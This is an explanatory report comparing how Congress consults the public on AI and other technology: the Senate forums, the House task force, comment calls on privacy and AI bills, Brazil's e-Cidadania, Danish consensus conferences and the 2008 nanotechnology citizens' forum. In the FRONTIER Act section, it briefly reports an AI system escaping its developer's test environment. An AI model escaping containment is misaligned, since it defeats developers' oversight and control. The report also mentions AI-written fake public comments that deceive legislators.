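A shadow report is an unofficial reply that critics publish alongside an official document. EPIC, which had sued NSCAI for access to its meetings, released one with 52 other organisations and advocates on 20 May 2024, five days after the roadmap. According to EPIC (2024), it combines a decade of research and advocacy on harms from AI, including work by affected communities. *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat* (2024), the copy published by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, credits 13 contributors,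 including the AI Now Institute, the Open Markets Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

The groups objected mainly to the order of consultation, arguing that "any legislative process that begins with industry in the driver's seat" will fail the public and make existing harms worse, as Axios (2024) reported. In their view, regulation and democratic accountability should shape innovation from the start, partly to stop large technology companies from gaining still more power.

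The speaker lists support this objection only in part. Industry had 41% of the places in the first six forums, the largest share but not a majority, and unions outnumbered companies at the forum on work. The president of Color of Change, a civil rights group that contributed to the shadow report, attended the forum on privacy and liability. The objection is fair for the opening forum, which had the most company leaders and the most senators, and for the roadmap, whose firmest commitment was to spend more on AI.

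The stronger point may be that the speakers did not control what the roadmap said. They could not vote on it or attach a dissent, as members of an advisory commission often can. A union or civil rights group that disagreed could only publish its own report and hope that senators read it. EPIC and its allies published one within a week, but the Senate had no procedure for receiving or answering it.

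### The House task force

Efforts to pass AI legislation had stalled by February 2024 despite the high-level meetings, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). On 20 February the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Each appointed 12 members. Jay Obernolte became chair, and Lieu, whose commission bill had stalled, became co-chair.

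The task force's members came from the committees responsible for different uses of AI. The even split between the parties was unusual, since the majority party normally holds more seats on a House committee. Seven of the 24 members represented California, where OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are based, although the state has only 52 of the 435 House seats.

The leaders asked the task force to explore how Congress could keep America ahead in AI while considering what guardrails might be appropriate. According to Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024), the task force would write a comprehensive report with guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals", developed in consultation with the committees.

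Much less is public about whom the House task force heard from than about the Senate's speakers. Lieu described the work as conversations with experts, extensive research and analysis among the members. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), the announcement from Hakeem Jeffries's office, thanks the leaders, members and staff but names no outside expert. Unlike the Senate's lists of speakers, it does not show whether the members spoke mainly to companies, universities or unions.

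Johnson and Jeffries received the report on 17 December 2024. It is 253 pages long and contains "66 key findings, and 89 recommendations, organized into 15 chapters" (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). Obernolte called it a roadmap for protecting consumers and encouraging investment. Lieu called it "only the first step" and added that AI hardware and software were changing so fast that the members were fully aware they "don't know what we don't know".

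The 118th Congress ended just over two weeks after the House report came out, so any bill based on the report would have to wait for the next Congress. NSCAI had avoided this problem by issuing recommendations as it went along. The Senate roadmap was much less detailed than the House report, but it left committees seven months to act on it.

### The two methods compared

The two chambers differed on the five questions for judging a consultation, beginning with who chooses the speakers. In the Senate, two Democrats and two Republicans chose 161 outsiders. In the House, the party leaders chose 24 of their own members, who then decided whom to consult. Both gave the parties equal weight, which few hearings do.

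The Senate's guests were mostly experts and representatives of organised interests, and anyone can check the proportions. The House members described their sources only as experts, which could mean professors, lobbyists or companies' chief scientists. Neither chamber selected ordinary people to take part. The case of a patient or job applicant turned down by an algorithm could reach the forums only if a union or advocacy group raised it.

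The forums' preparation was closer to that of a hearing. Speakers sent statements and senators had the summer briefings, but nobody had to give either group a balanced set of papers. Two or three hours shared among 15 to 20 speakers was also too short to work through a technical subject. The task force had ten months and could return to a question, which probably helps explain why its report is eight times as long as the Senate roadmap.

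Neither method was as open as an ordinary hearing. The Senate closed the discussions to the public but published the names and statements, so an outsider can compare what speakers asked for with what the senators recommended. The House published a detailed report, which is more useful to someone drafting a bill. With little extra work, the Senate could have released a recording after each forum, and the House leaders could have listed the people consulted in their announcement.

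No rule required either chamber to respond to the speakers. The four senators and the 24 representatives both produced written documents, which is more than most committees do after a hearing on a general subject. But they wrote for their colleagues and did not have to explain to any speaker why they had left a proposal out. The House members had an advantage in getting results because they sat on the committees that would handle the bills, while Schumer had to rely on the committee chairs to take up the roadmap.

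By 2026 smaller groups of members had taken over much of the work. In the House, Obernolte wrote the June draft bill with Lori Trahan, who had not been on the task force. In October he sponsored the bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment with Don Beyer and Bill Foster, two Democrats who had been on the task force. In the Senate, a group of negotiators was working on an AI bill in September. Such talks are as private as the forums were, and usually have no published guest list. Obernolte and Trahan, however, published their text before introducing it, so people outside Congress could send in objections.

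## Open calls for written comments

Members of Congress have two common ways to hear from people they have not invited. They can publish a request for information, which is a set of questions with a deadline for replies, or release a draft bill for comment. They tend to use a request when they don't yet have a text. Neither method requires a vote, so the members in charge decide how long to wait, what to ask and whether to publish the replies. They have no duty to answer the comments, unlike an agency writing a rule.

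### The 2025 request on data privacy

In February 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee formed a working group to write a national privacy law. On 21 February the group issued its questions in the *Privacy Working Group Request For Information* (2025). Anyone could email a reply of up to 3,500 words by 7 April and attach data, reports or case studies.

The group asked 16 questions under six headings, so a reply that covered them all had little more than 200 words for each. Several questions used legal terms such as "controllers" and "processors" or referred to existing laws only by their initials. These would be easy for a trade association's lawyer to answer, but probably not for a parent worried about a child's data. Some of the wording also favoured particular answers. The group asked about "the costs associated with fragmentation" of state laws but not about the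 benefits of letting states differ, although it asked about both the benefits and the costs of enforcement by expert agencies.

Only one question concerned AI. The group noted that most comprehensive state privacy laws regulate AI through rules on automated decision-making, and asked how a federal law should account for those rules. It did not ask whether automated decisions had harmed anyone, or what protection people would want.

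The House Energy and Commerce Committee received more than 250 written replies, and the working group met more than 170 organisations, according to the committee's *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy Bills*. The request contained no promise to publish the replies, so outsiders could mainly read those that respondents had posted themselves, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) did. IAPP's *Federal privacy law analysis of comments to the House Privacy Working Group* (2025) covers 45 public replies, fewer than a fifth of the total. These included replies from trade associations, advocacy groups, think tanks, state legislators and state enforcement agencies, but IAPP mentions none from a private individual.

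The table compares those replies with the SECURE Data Act, the bill that the working group introduced in April 2026.

| Proposal | Support in the 45 public replies | In the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law overrides stronger state privacy laws | 35 replies | Yes |
| The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is the main or joint enforcer | About 82% | Yes, with state attorneys general |
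| A strict limit on the data companies collect | 20% | No, a looser limit |
| A right for individuals to sue | 13% | No |

IAPP's figures on overriding state laws are slightly unreliable because the replies for, against and neutral add up to 50, but the majority is clear either way.

The bill matches the majority on all four points, but this does not show that the replies influenced it. For example, the Chamber suggested limiting companies to data that is "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for a disclosed purpose, and the bill uses almost the same words. But that standard was already in force in states such as Colorado and Texas. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* finds that the bill closely resembles many state laws, so staff could have taken the phrase from one of those.

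The working group also had to find a plan that the committee's Republicans could agree on, according to remarks in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Commerce Manufacturing and Trade Hosts Hearing on SECURE Data Act*. Staff spent "countless hours" on work that included reading the replies, but a proposal those Republicans would not accept had little chance, even if the evidence for it was good. The advocacy group EPIC had asked for a strict limit on data collection and a right to sue. IAPP's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress* reported that EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, spoke at that hearing and objected that the bill had neither.

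On AI, the sponsors gave people a right to opt out of certain automated decisions, as most state laws do. Two technology trade groups had argued against AI-specific rules in a privacy law. A fifth of the public replies backed overriding state AI laws, and the rest opposed the idea or did not mention it.

In early 2025, the White House requested comments on its AI Action Plan, a statement of the administration's AI policy. It received more than 10,000 from companies, campaign groups and private individuals, roughly 40 times the number the committee received. It published the comments, so anyone could check who had asked for what.

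### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. They published an opinion article calling for feedback the same day, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Four other members, two from each party, supported the release.

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" but gave no deadline, no address to send them to and no questions to answer. Trahan hoped to hear from workers as well as researchers. Without an address, a warehouse worker would have to find out whom to contact, which a lobbyist who knew the sponsors' staff would already know.

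Commenters were also reacting to a deal that the two sponsors had already made. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support overriding state AI laws, and LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes the text as the product of intense negotiation between the two sponsors. A major change in response to comments could have led one of them to withdraw.

Many of the known responses were public statements. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Ten days after the release, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. The sponsors do not appear to have published the comments they received, so it is not known how many there were or who sent them.

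On 23 July, seven weeks after the release, the same six members introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in September. The table combines findings from *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute commentary that compares the two texts, and *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

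| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Advanced AI models, the workforce, cybersecurity, research | Advanced AI models only |
| Smallest developers covered | Depends on revenue | Any developer using more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Override of state AI laws | All rules on developing models, for three years | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
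| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Government power to suspend a model in an emergency | No | Yes |

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the six, credited input from researchers, experts and civil society advocates, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He did not mention the workers Trahan had hoped to hear from. As a sponsor, Peters had reason to praise the consultation. ARI's statement is better evidence because ARI still wanted major changes but agreed that the sponsors had addressed some of the concerns public interest groups had raised.

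Neither account links a specific comment to a specific change, and other causes are plausible. In the week the six introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an AI system had just escaped from its developer's test environment. That news alone was a reason to shorten the reporting deadline. The bill also closed a gap in the draft that would have exempted developers with plenty of money but no revenue. The Canary Institute had complained about this gap, but only two days before it published its commentary on the bill, which was too late to have caused the change.

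The sponsors partly met the objections to overriding state laws by narrowing the override, but they also removed its time limit, so opponents may think the new version is worse. ARI objected that the override would take effect immediately, while the private auditors meant to check AI companies would take years to establish. The sponsors did not explain in their announcement why they dropped the whistleblower protection, which the Canary Institute had considered the draft's best provision.

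### Noveck's proposals

Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House Administration subcommittee on 17 December 2025 that governments have found it easier to collect comments than to use them. In her written testimony, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, she recalls working for an incoming president's transition team that asked the public for ideas, received 44,000, and had no way to find the good ones. Congress receives more than 81 million communications a year, and its committee staff is about 40% smaller than in 1980.

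The British government estimates that 25 analysts need three months to process 30,000 responses, or 400 per analyst each month. At that rate, the 10,000 comments the White House received would take 25 analysts a month. One analyst could process the 250 privacy replies in under three weeks, though long policy submissions surely take more time than the average response.

Noveck thinks AI can now do much of the sorting, but that the questions matter as much as the software. Asking for evidence can bring in information that staff didn't have, whereas people asked what they think tend to send opinions. She bases this on Peer-to-Patent, a project she helped build for the US patent office. Examiners asked the public whether an invention had existed before the application, and got useful technical information with little spam.

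Two existing House recommendations provided the basis for her proposals. Recommendation 174 is to study options for a platform where constituents could comment on pending bills, and Recommendation 176 is to study options for a platform where committees could gather comments and evidence. The House could satisfy both by completing a study, without opening either platform. When Noveck testified, she treated both as work still to be done and proposed a small trial of each:

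- **Questions for hearings (176).** Before a few hearings, the subcommittee would invite the public to suggest questions for witnesses, explain why they matter and attach evidence. AI would remove duplicates and group the rest by subject. Members could use any of the questions or none.
- **Comments on a bill (174).** A committee would choose one bill, or even one subsection, and ask where the language was unclear, what effects it might have and what wording would be better. It would then publish a short summary of which suggestions it had adopted, which it had not, and why.

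The published summary would be the most valuable part, because it would give commenters some of what the law guarantees them when agencies write rules. A summary published with the FRONTIER Act would have shown why the whistleblower section disappeared. Noveck also suggested asking the public which problems matter most before a committee starts drafting, and creating a permanent team to run these consultations.

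Noveck expects the trials to cost little or nothing. That estimate seems low, since staff would still have to publicise each call, check the software's output and write the summary. She also offered tools built by her own students, so she was partly recommending her own programme.

Some of her examples come from legislatures. Before drafting a bill to spend a $250 million legal settlement, the St. Louis Board of Aldermen, the city's legislature, asked residents how to use the money. More than 16,000 people took part and submitted over 1,000 ideas. Software grouped the ideas and linked back to the original comments. City departments refined the proposals, residents reviewed them again, and the aldermen passed the bill. Germany has let experts and civil society groups attach suggestions to individual clauses of draft laws. Other examples are less relevant to consultation, such as the European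 Parliament's chatbot for searching its archives.

The Federation of American Scientists recruited more than 600 volunteer scientists, who contributed questions and information to over 40 congressional hearings. At a June 2019 Senate Finance Committee hearing on foreign threats to publicly funded research, Senator Ron Wyden read out a foreign researcher's testimony, which the project had supplied. Because the federation recruited experts, the project did little to bring in ordinary constituents.

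### Public questions in Brazil's Senate

Brazil's Federal Senate has taken public questions for its hearings since 2015, through a website called e-Cidadania ("e-citizenship"). Noveck describes it as the strongest model for Congress. It works as follows:

1. Staff open a page for each hearing on the Senate's website.
2. They notify people who took part in earlier hearings on related subjects, such as teachers or farmers.
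3. People send questions before the hearing or while watching it live. Those without internet access can use a free phone line.
4. Staff remove abusive and repetitive questions and sort the rest by topic. They have begun using AI to group similar questions and pick out unusual ones.
5. Staff pass the most relevant questions to the committee chair, who decides whether and how to use them.

The notices increase participation three- to fourfold and bring in more relevant questions. In 2023, the Senate received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings, or about 84 per hearing. In 2024, it received 69,000 for 440 hearings, or about 157 per hearing. According to the official who runs the service, chairs now ask for the list of questions if it arrives late.

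Noveck also reports that senators responded to roughly 90% "of them", which may mean 90% of the questions, or that senators used public questions at 90% of the hearings. The first reading is hard to believe unless senators answered questions in groups, because a typical hearing in 2024 would have covered more than 140. Noveck's figures come from a study by her own research centre and measure use of the service, not its effect on laws.

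The service has probably lasted partly because it takes senators little effort. They can ignore any question, and using a good one takes a minute. Madrid's city government asked much more of participants on its platform, Decide Madrid. A proposal needed support from 1% of the population, and its author waited more than a year for a final decision. Residents submitted over 28,000 proposals in seven years, and the city enacted one.

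### Mass comments and self-selection

A large number of comments can be misleading. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for about 8.5 million of these to support the repeal, and one college student had generated 7.7 million opposing it.

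Many of those comments repeated the same text, which software can detect. AI makes the fakes harder to find because it can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted about 1,000 computer-written comments on a change to health insurance for poorer people in Idaho. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Language models have improved a great deal since then.

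Noveck's method of asking for evidence offers some protection against mass campaigns, because staff need to read a study only once even if a thousand people send it. But AI can invent a study or a personal experience, so staff would have to check anything they relied on. Noveck thinks the risks of spam and of AI programs corresponding with each other are manageable, but her testimony gives few details on how to handle them. She is more specific about errors in AI summaries, saying that staff should limit the software to the submitted text, require links to the original comments and review the result. These precautions would catch a comment the software invented more easily than one it left out.

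Organised interests can also generate many comments without deception. The Chamber and nearly 40 other trade associations jointly supported one approach to privacy law. If several of them also replied separately to the House request, a simple tally of responses would include the same position several times.

Even honest comments come from people who knew about the call and had the time and confidence to reply. Brazil's notices widen the group, but they go to people who have already taken part. Self-selection does little harm when a committee wants to find mistakes in a draft, because one engineer who spots a bad definition is enough. It matters much more when members treat the replies as public opinion. A 2026 survey cited by Hendrix found that 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A committee could not have learned that by counting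 letters. But the survey doesn't show what respondents would think after hearing the arguments, which organisers of citizens' panels try to find out.

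## Citizens' panels and the 2003 nanotechnology law

A citizens' panel is a small group chosen to resemble the population. Its members read background material, question experts and write a report.

The best-known type is the consensus conference. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised Denmark's parliament, developed it in the 1980s. In 2003 Congress named the method in a law on nanotechnology, which means making and using materials and devices between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre.)

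### How a Danish consensus conference works

The Board first chose a subject. For 2002, it selected six projects of various kinds from 172 suggestions, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology*.

For each conference, the Board invited about 2,000 randomly chosen people to apply. Applicants wrote a letter about themselves and their reasons for taking part. The Board then drew up a varied pool of 120 to 150 applicants and picked a panel of 14, according to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation. Other accounts give panels of 12 to 16. The Board did not pick the panel at random. It balanced age, gender, employment and home region, but it also wanted people who were open-minded about the subject and keen to debate it, as Scheufele (2011) points out in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End*.

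Panel members read briefing material by an expert journalist and spent two weekends studying the subject together. They also set the agenda by writing the questions for the experts, which *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* treats as central to the method. In a congressional hearing, by contrast, legislators ask the questions while the public watches.

The final conference was public and took a long weekend. In a case Participedia describes, 14 people met from 12 to 15 March 1999 to discuss genetically modified food. At these conferences, experts with a range of opinions answered the panel's questions on the first day, according to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*. Panel members could then press for clearer answers in an open session. Afterward, the panel withdrew with a facilitator to write its report, often working into the early hours. The members had to agree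 on the whole text and were not supposed to reach agreement by majority vote or bargaining, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*.

The Board sent the report to parliament and the press. Parliament had created the Board, whose job was to advise parliament and the government. The Board's annual budget was about 10 million kroner, a little under $2 million in 2010.

### Evidence of influence

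The most cited example is from 1987. After a conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, the Danish parliament decided not to fund gene technology on animals in a research programme. The timing suggests that the panel had some influence, though members of parliament may have had doubts of their own.

Even in Denmark, the link to parliament depended on an institution that politicians could close. Parliament gave the Board a new founding law in June 1995, three months before the US Office of Technology Assessment shut. But Denmark abolished the public body in June 2012, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. A non-profit foundation with the same name took over and has to earn its income commercially.

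Other countries offer stronger cases. *Disrupting deliberation* (King and Smith, 2024) reports that Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 contributed to the change in the constitutional status of abortion, and that committees of the British parliament have commissioned national assemblies. In both countries, public authorities asked for the panels' advice. The United States held its first consensus conference in April 1997, on telecommunications and the future of democracy, but American panels had no equivalent of the Danish Board to carry their reports to legislators.

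### The clause in the 2003 act

President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on 3 December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research at five agencies over four years. Legislators wanted to stay ahead of Japan, Europe and China, but they also knew that public opposition had damaged the markets for nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Some fears about nanotechnology were extreme, such as the fear that tiny self-copying robots would consume the natural world.

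The 2003 act requires the national research programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns while the technology is being developed. The concerns it names include the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Section 2(b)(10)(D) requires the programme to hold regular discussions with the public, using methods "such as citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate".

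The House version of the bill provided for panels of citizens to evaluate nanotechnology research from time to time, according to the blog Technopolis, which supported the idea. The blog said critics were mistaken to argue that citizen participation in technology assessment had not worked. By the summer of 2003, the Senate bill no longer mentioned panels or consensus conferences. The final act mentioned both again, but as examples of ways to gather public input, not as a means of evaluating research. The blog still thought this was "something of a first in U.S. lawmaking".

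The words "such as" and "as appropriate" left officials free to choose the methods. They had to hold public discussions, but a series of lectures at a museum might have been enough. The clause does not specify how many events to hold, when to hold the first one or how to choose participants, and the act sets aside no specific sum for the events. The term "consensus conference" was also ambiguous. Dick Sclove, an advocate of the Danish method, pointed out that the National Institutes of Health already used the term for meetings that were nothing like open discussions among citizens.

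The act is firmer about what happens to the public's suggestions, at least on paper. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal research, must "take into consideration" suggestions from the public discussions when it sets the programme's goals, plans and budget. However, the Council's annual report to Congress must analyse how far the programme has adopted the recommendations of a separate advisory panel, whose members come mainly from universities and industry, but need not do the same for the public's suggestions.

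### Fisher and Mahajan's argument

The act also requires the programme to speed up the use of nanotechnology by private companies, including start-ups. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent*, argue that this conflicts with the duty to consider social concerns. Officials who want the programme's products to be first on the market have a reason not to wait for public discussion of whether those products are a good idea. The act does not specify which duty comes first. Fisher and Mahajan thought the act could become either a way to get nanotechnology past a wary public or a new model for developing technology, depending on how officials carried it out.

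The evidence on how seriously Congress took social and ethical questions is mixed. The House science committee rejected an amendment that would have reserved at least 5% of the programme's money for research on them. But John Marburger, the president's science adviser, described the act's social provisions as "heavy machinery" and took them as a sign of unusual interest in Congress. The political theorist Langdon Winner had warned the committee in April 2003 against funding ethics research that had no connection to policy. He had in mind the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, which critics thought had little power to influence decisions.

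The two duties can be compatible. Six days after Bush signed the act, Phillip Bond, a senior official at the Commerce Department, said that dealing with ethical issues early made business sense. A company can learn from a panel that customers want a safety test, carry out the test and sell more. The duties conflict when a panel wants a product delayed or abandoned, because the officials who must consider its advice are also responsible for getting the product to market faster.

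### What officials did under the clause

The act set up a National Nanotechnology Coordination Office and made it responsible for the public discussions. The office's best-documented work under the clause is preparation for them. In about 2006 the programme held a workshop on public participation, with a handout describing models that organisers could copy. These included an online discussion of an Environmental Protection Agency policy, community forums on genetics, and a course in South Carolina that had introduced about 130 people to nanotechnology. None of the models in the handout was a Danish-style panel, whose members write a joint report.

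A project on reproductive genetics held town hall meetings for 536 people in six cities and also ran small online groups. Hudson's *The Genetic Town Hall* reports that the meetings attracted more people with fixed views than the online groups did, but also drew politicians and journalists. The online groups were more representative and discussed the subject in more depth, but had less effect on policy. Legislators in Washington State asked for their own town hall after two of them took part in the one in Seattle.

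Other agencies paid for most of the known events. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, sponsored forums at museums in Boston, South Carolina and St. Louis between 2006 and 2008. The forums covered privacy, health and the environment, according to *Nanotechnology*, a record of the series. The NSF also funded the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which organised the event that came closest to the Danish model.

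### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The forum took place in March 2008 at universities in Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, New Hampshire and Wisconsin. It covered human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology and related fields to improve people's abilities, for example with brain implants. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) describe in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* how they adapted the consensus conference to a large country by linking six local panels online.

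The organisers recruited through newspaper and internet advertisements, not random invitations. They sent each participant a 61-page briefing that experts had checked. One of its two outside reviewers was a project manager from the Danish Board of Technology. The briefing included invented scenes from the future, such as a chip that feeds information into the brain during sleep. Each panel met in person for a weekend. The six panels then joined nine two-hour online sessions and questioned five experts in some of them. Each panel then met for a second weekend to write its own report. Participants received $500 for completing the process.

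Accounts of the forum differ on the number of participants because some include people who didn't finish. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) reports that 86 people took part and 74 of them finished. The organisers' report gives the figure as 74, while their brochure, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*, gives it as 86.

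Half of the participants were women and 65% were white, both close to the national figures. But only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% of Americans, and 41% called themselves liberal, compared with 25%. Almost a third had been to graduate school, more than three times the national share.

In their reports, all six panels expressed concern about whether regulation would be effective and asked for more public information, including more panels. Five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement, and five wanted fair access to the technologies. Four asked for ethicists to have a formal role in decisions. These recommendations are fairly general, but some panels also proposed a new regulatory agency.

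### From 82% to 66%

Participants answered the same questionnaire before and after the forum. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%. NC State's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* emphasized this result, and its title presents it as a general rule.

Another question on the same subject produced a different picture. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, gives the answers:

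| Opinion on nanotechnology for human enhancement | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks exceed benefits | 6 | 28 |
| Risks equal benefits | 16 | 23 |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23 | 46 |
| No opinion | 55 | 3 |

The share of participants who thought the benefits were greater doubled, because most people who had no opinion at the start formed one. Among those with an opinion, the share who thought the benefits were greater barely changed, from about 51% before the forum to 47% afterwards, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 13% to 29%. Participants became more cautious but did not turn against the technology, and 98% were hopeful about it both before and after.

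The answers about particular uses may be more helpful to a legislator. Support for implants that send information from one person's brain to another's fell from 31% to 11%, while support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%. The participants' distinction between curing illness and improving healthy people matches the recommendation in five of the six reports.

It is less clear why participants changed their minds. Their average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3, but Cobb found that these scores did not explain the changes in opinion. There was also no control group, so the questionnaires cannot separate the effect of the discussions from that of the briefing or anything else participants read or heard that month.

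Cobb tested whether panel members drifted towards the majority's initial view, as critics of group discussion worry they will. On risks and benefits, only one of the six panels moved further in the direction it had started in, and that change was not statistically significant. He cautions that most participants had never thought much about human enhancement. The pressure to conform might be stronger on a subject that already divides people, such as stem cells.

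### A report without a reader

The organisers told applicants that the aim was to produce recommendations for policymakers, but no policymaker had agreed to receive them. According to the book chapter *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, the main contact with Congress came a year after the forum. On 9 March 2009, researchers briefed the congressional nanotechnology caucus, an informal group of interested members, and handed out summaries of the recommendations. The Colorado participants also wrote an open letter asking their representatives in Congress to listen.

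Powell and colleagues analysed interviews with 13 of the 14 members of the Wisconsin panel. Only one firmly expected the panel's report to have an effect, five did not, and the others were hopeful or unsure. Most saw the forum as a research project, and one joked about Stanley Milgram, the psychologist who tested obedience by telling people to give others electric shocks.

The questionnaires show the same thing on a larger scale. After the forum, participants felt slightly more able to take part in politics and slightly less confident that officials cared what they thought. Cobb attributes the drop in confidence to the forum's lack of connection to policy, which seems likely, although both changes were small.

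Over two online sessions, participants from nearly every site asked about pollution, workers' safety and waste in more than 40 comments. The moderators repeatedly ruled these questions off topic because the subject was human enhancement. When an Arizona participant asked how Native American governments could make their objections heard, another participant doubted that the experts could help, and the first eventually gave up. The moderators had a reason, since most enhancement technologies did not yet exist and nobody could study their waste. But citizens set the agenda in a Danish conference, whereas here they could choose their questions only within a subject that researchers had defined. Only three of the six final reports mentioned damage to the environment.

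Most of the Wisconsin participants were happier with the in-person meetings, where all 13 interviewees felt heard and comfortable. Across the six sites, the share of participants who preferred to meet face to face rose from 33% before the forum to 70% after it. This preference is a problem for the model, because the online sessions made a national forum possible.

Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, are more positive. They regard the forum as proof that the method can work across three time zones and fits American political habits. Both had helped to run the California panel, so they were partly judging their own work. The forum showed that ordinary people can learn a difficult subject and write sensible recommendations, but it could not show that anyone in government would use them.

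### Is consensus the right aim?

A consensus report is easy for a legislator to quote, but it may hide where people still disagree and why, which is what the legislator most needs to know. Scheufele reports that researchers have argued both that the pressure to agree makes members' positions more extreme and that it moderates them, with no consistent evidence for either.

In 2008, about 90% of participants thought their panel's report accurately reflected their own preferences, and only 3% objected to many of its main points. This suggests that few people felt forced to sign something they rejected. But some of the Wisconsin participants told interviewers that they had kept strong opinions to themselves, to avoid conflict or because time was short. The questionnaire would not detect that, because a person can endorse a report and still regret what it leaves out. The organisers were right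 not to push the six panels to agree, since comparing their reports shows which concerns came up everywhere.

Cobb doubts that consensus conferences are necessarily better than cheaper ways of informing people, and calls for direct comparisons. Scheufele goes further, arguing that a small group of volunteers can never represent public opinion, however carefully the organisers balance it. In an American deliberative poll, which starts from a random sample, only 300 of 869 people accepted the invitation to attend, and they were more interested in politics than those who stayed at home. The five most talkative people in each group made more than half the comments. Scheufele also found that newspapers rarely covered public meetings on science, so people who did not attend were unlikely to learn from the discussions.

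Powell (2011) objects to the idea of an "ordinary citizen", arguing that nobody is typical and that the label reinforces the division between experts and everyone else. The Arizona participant who spoke about Native American land, for example, was useful to the forum because her position was unusual.

As with written comments, self-selection does less harm when a legislature is looking for problems than when it wants to measure opinion. Even so, a Republican legislator could fairly ask what a panel with more Republicans would have noticed.

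For either purpose, it matters how the organisers present the subject. In *Experts on public trial* (2007), a study of a Danish conference, Blok urges organisers to leave the issues as open as possible at the start. Scheufele replies that no presentation is neutral, and that a fair one offers several ways of looking at the subject. The 2008 briefing was balanced on enhancement, but some participants complained that it was too futuristic and barely mentioned the risks of products already on sale.

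### Section 11 of S. 1482

In July 2009, four months after the briefing for the caucus, Senator John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to renew the 2003 act. Three other Democrats and one Republican, Olympia Snowe of Maine, joined him. Section 11 of the bill, the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2009* (U.S. Congress, 2009, S. 1482), left the 2003 clause in place and added specific duties for the director of the coordination office.

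| Subject | 2003 act | S. 1482, section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| First event | No deadline | Within six months |
| Number of events | "Regular and ongoing" | One large and one small forum within 18 months, then at least one forum a year |
| Method | Panels, consensus conferences, educational events or similar, "as appropriate" | Deliberative forums |
| Participants | No criteria | Diverse in age, geography, income, ethnicity and education |
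| Report to Congress on the conclusions | Not required | Within a year of each forum |
| Money for the events | No specific sum | $2 million |

The reporting rule would have dealt with the main failing of the 2008 forum. The director would have had to send the Senate Commerce and House Science committees a summary of the results, along with a report that the small forum's participants had issued and approved themselves, so officials could not have softened the citizens' conclusions by rewriting them. The bill required the participants' approval but did not mention consensus, so the report could have set out a disagreement.

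Another section of the bill would have required the director to arrange outside reviews of the programme by the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. The reviews would have covered, among other things, how well the programme used the results of public deliberation in its decisions, which was the question the 2003 act left out.

As a model for a law on another technology, section 11 has several weaknesses. The five criteria do not include political views, although the 2008 participants differed most obviously from the public in this respect. The section does not require organisers to choose people at random, give them balanced material or let them question experts. It also requires the director to bring universities, companies, unions, environmental groups and consumer groups into the forums alongside citizens, so under the bill a lobbyist could have sat on the small forum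 and approved its text. In Denmark such groups appear as witnesses, and the citizens write the report without them.

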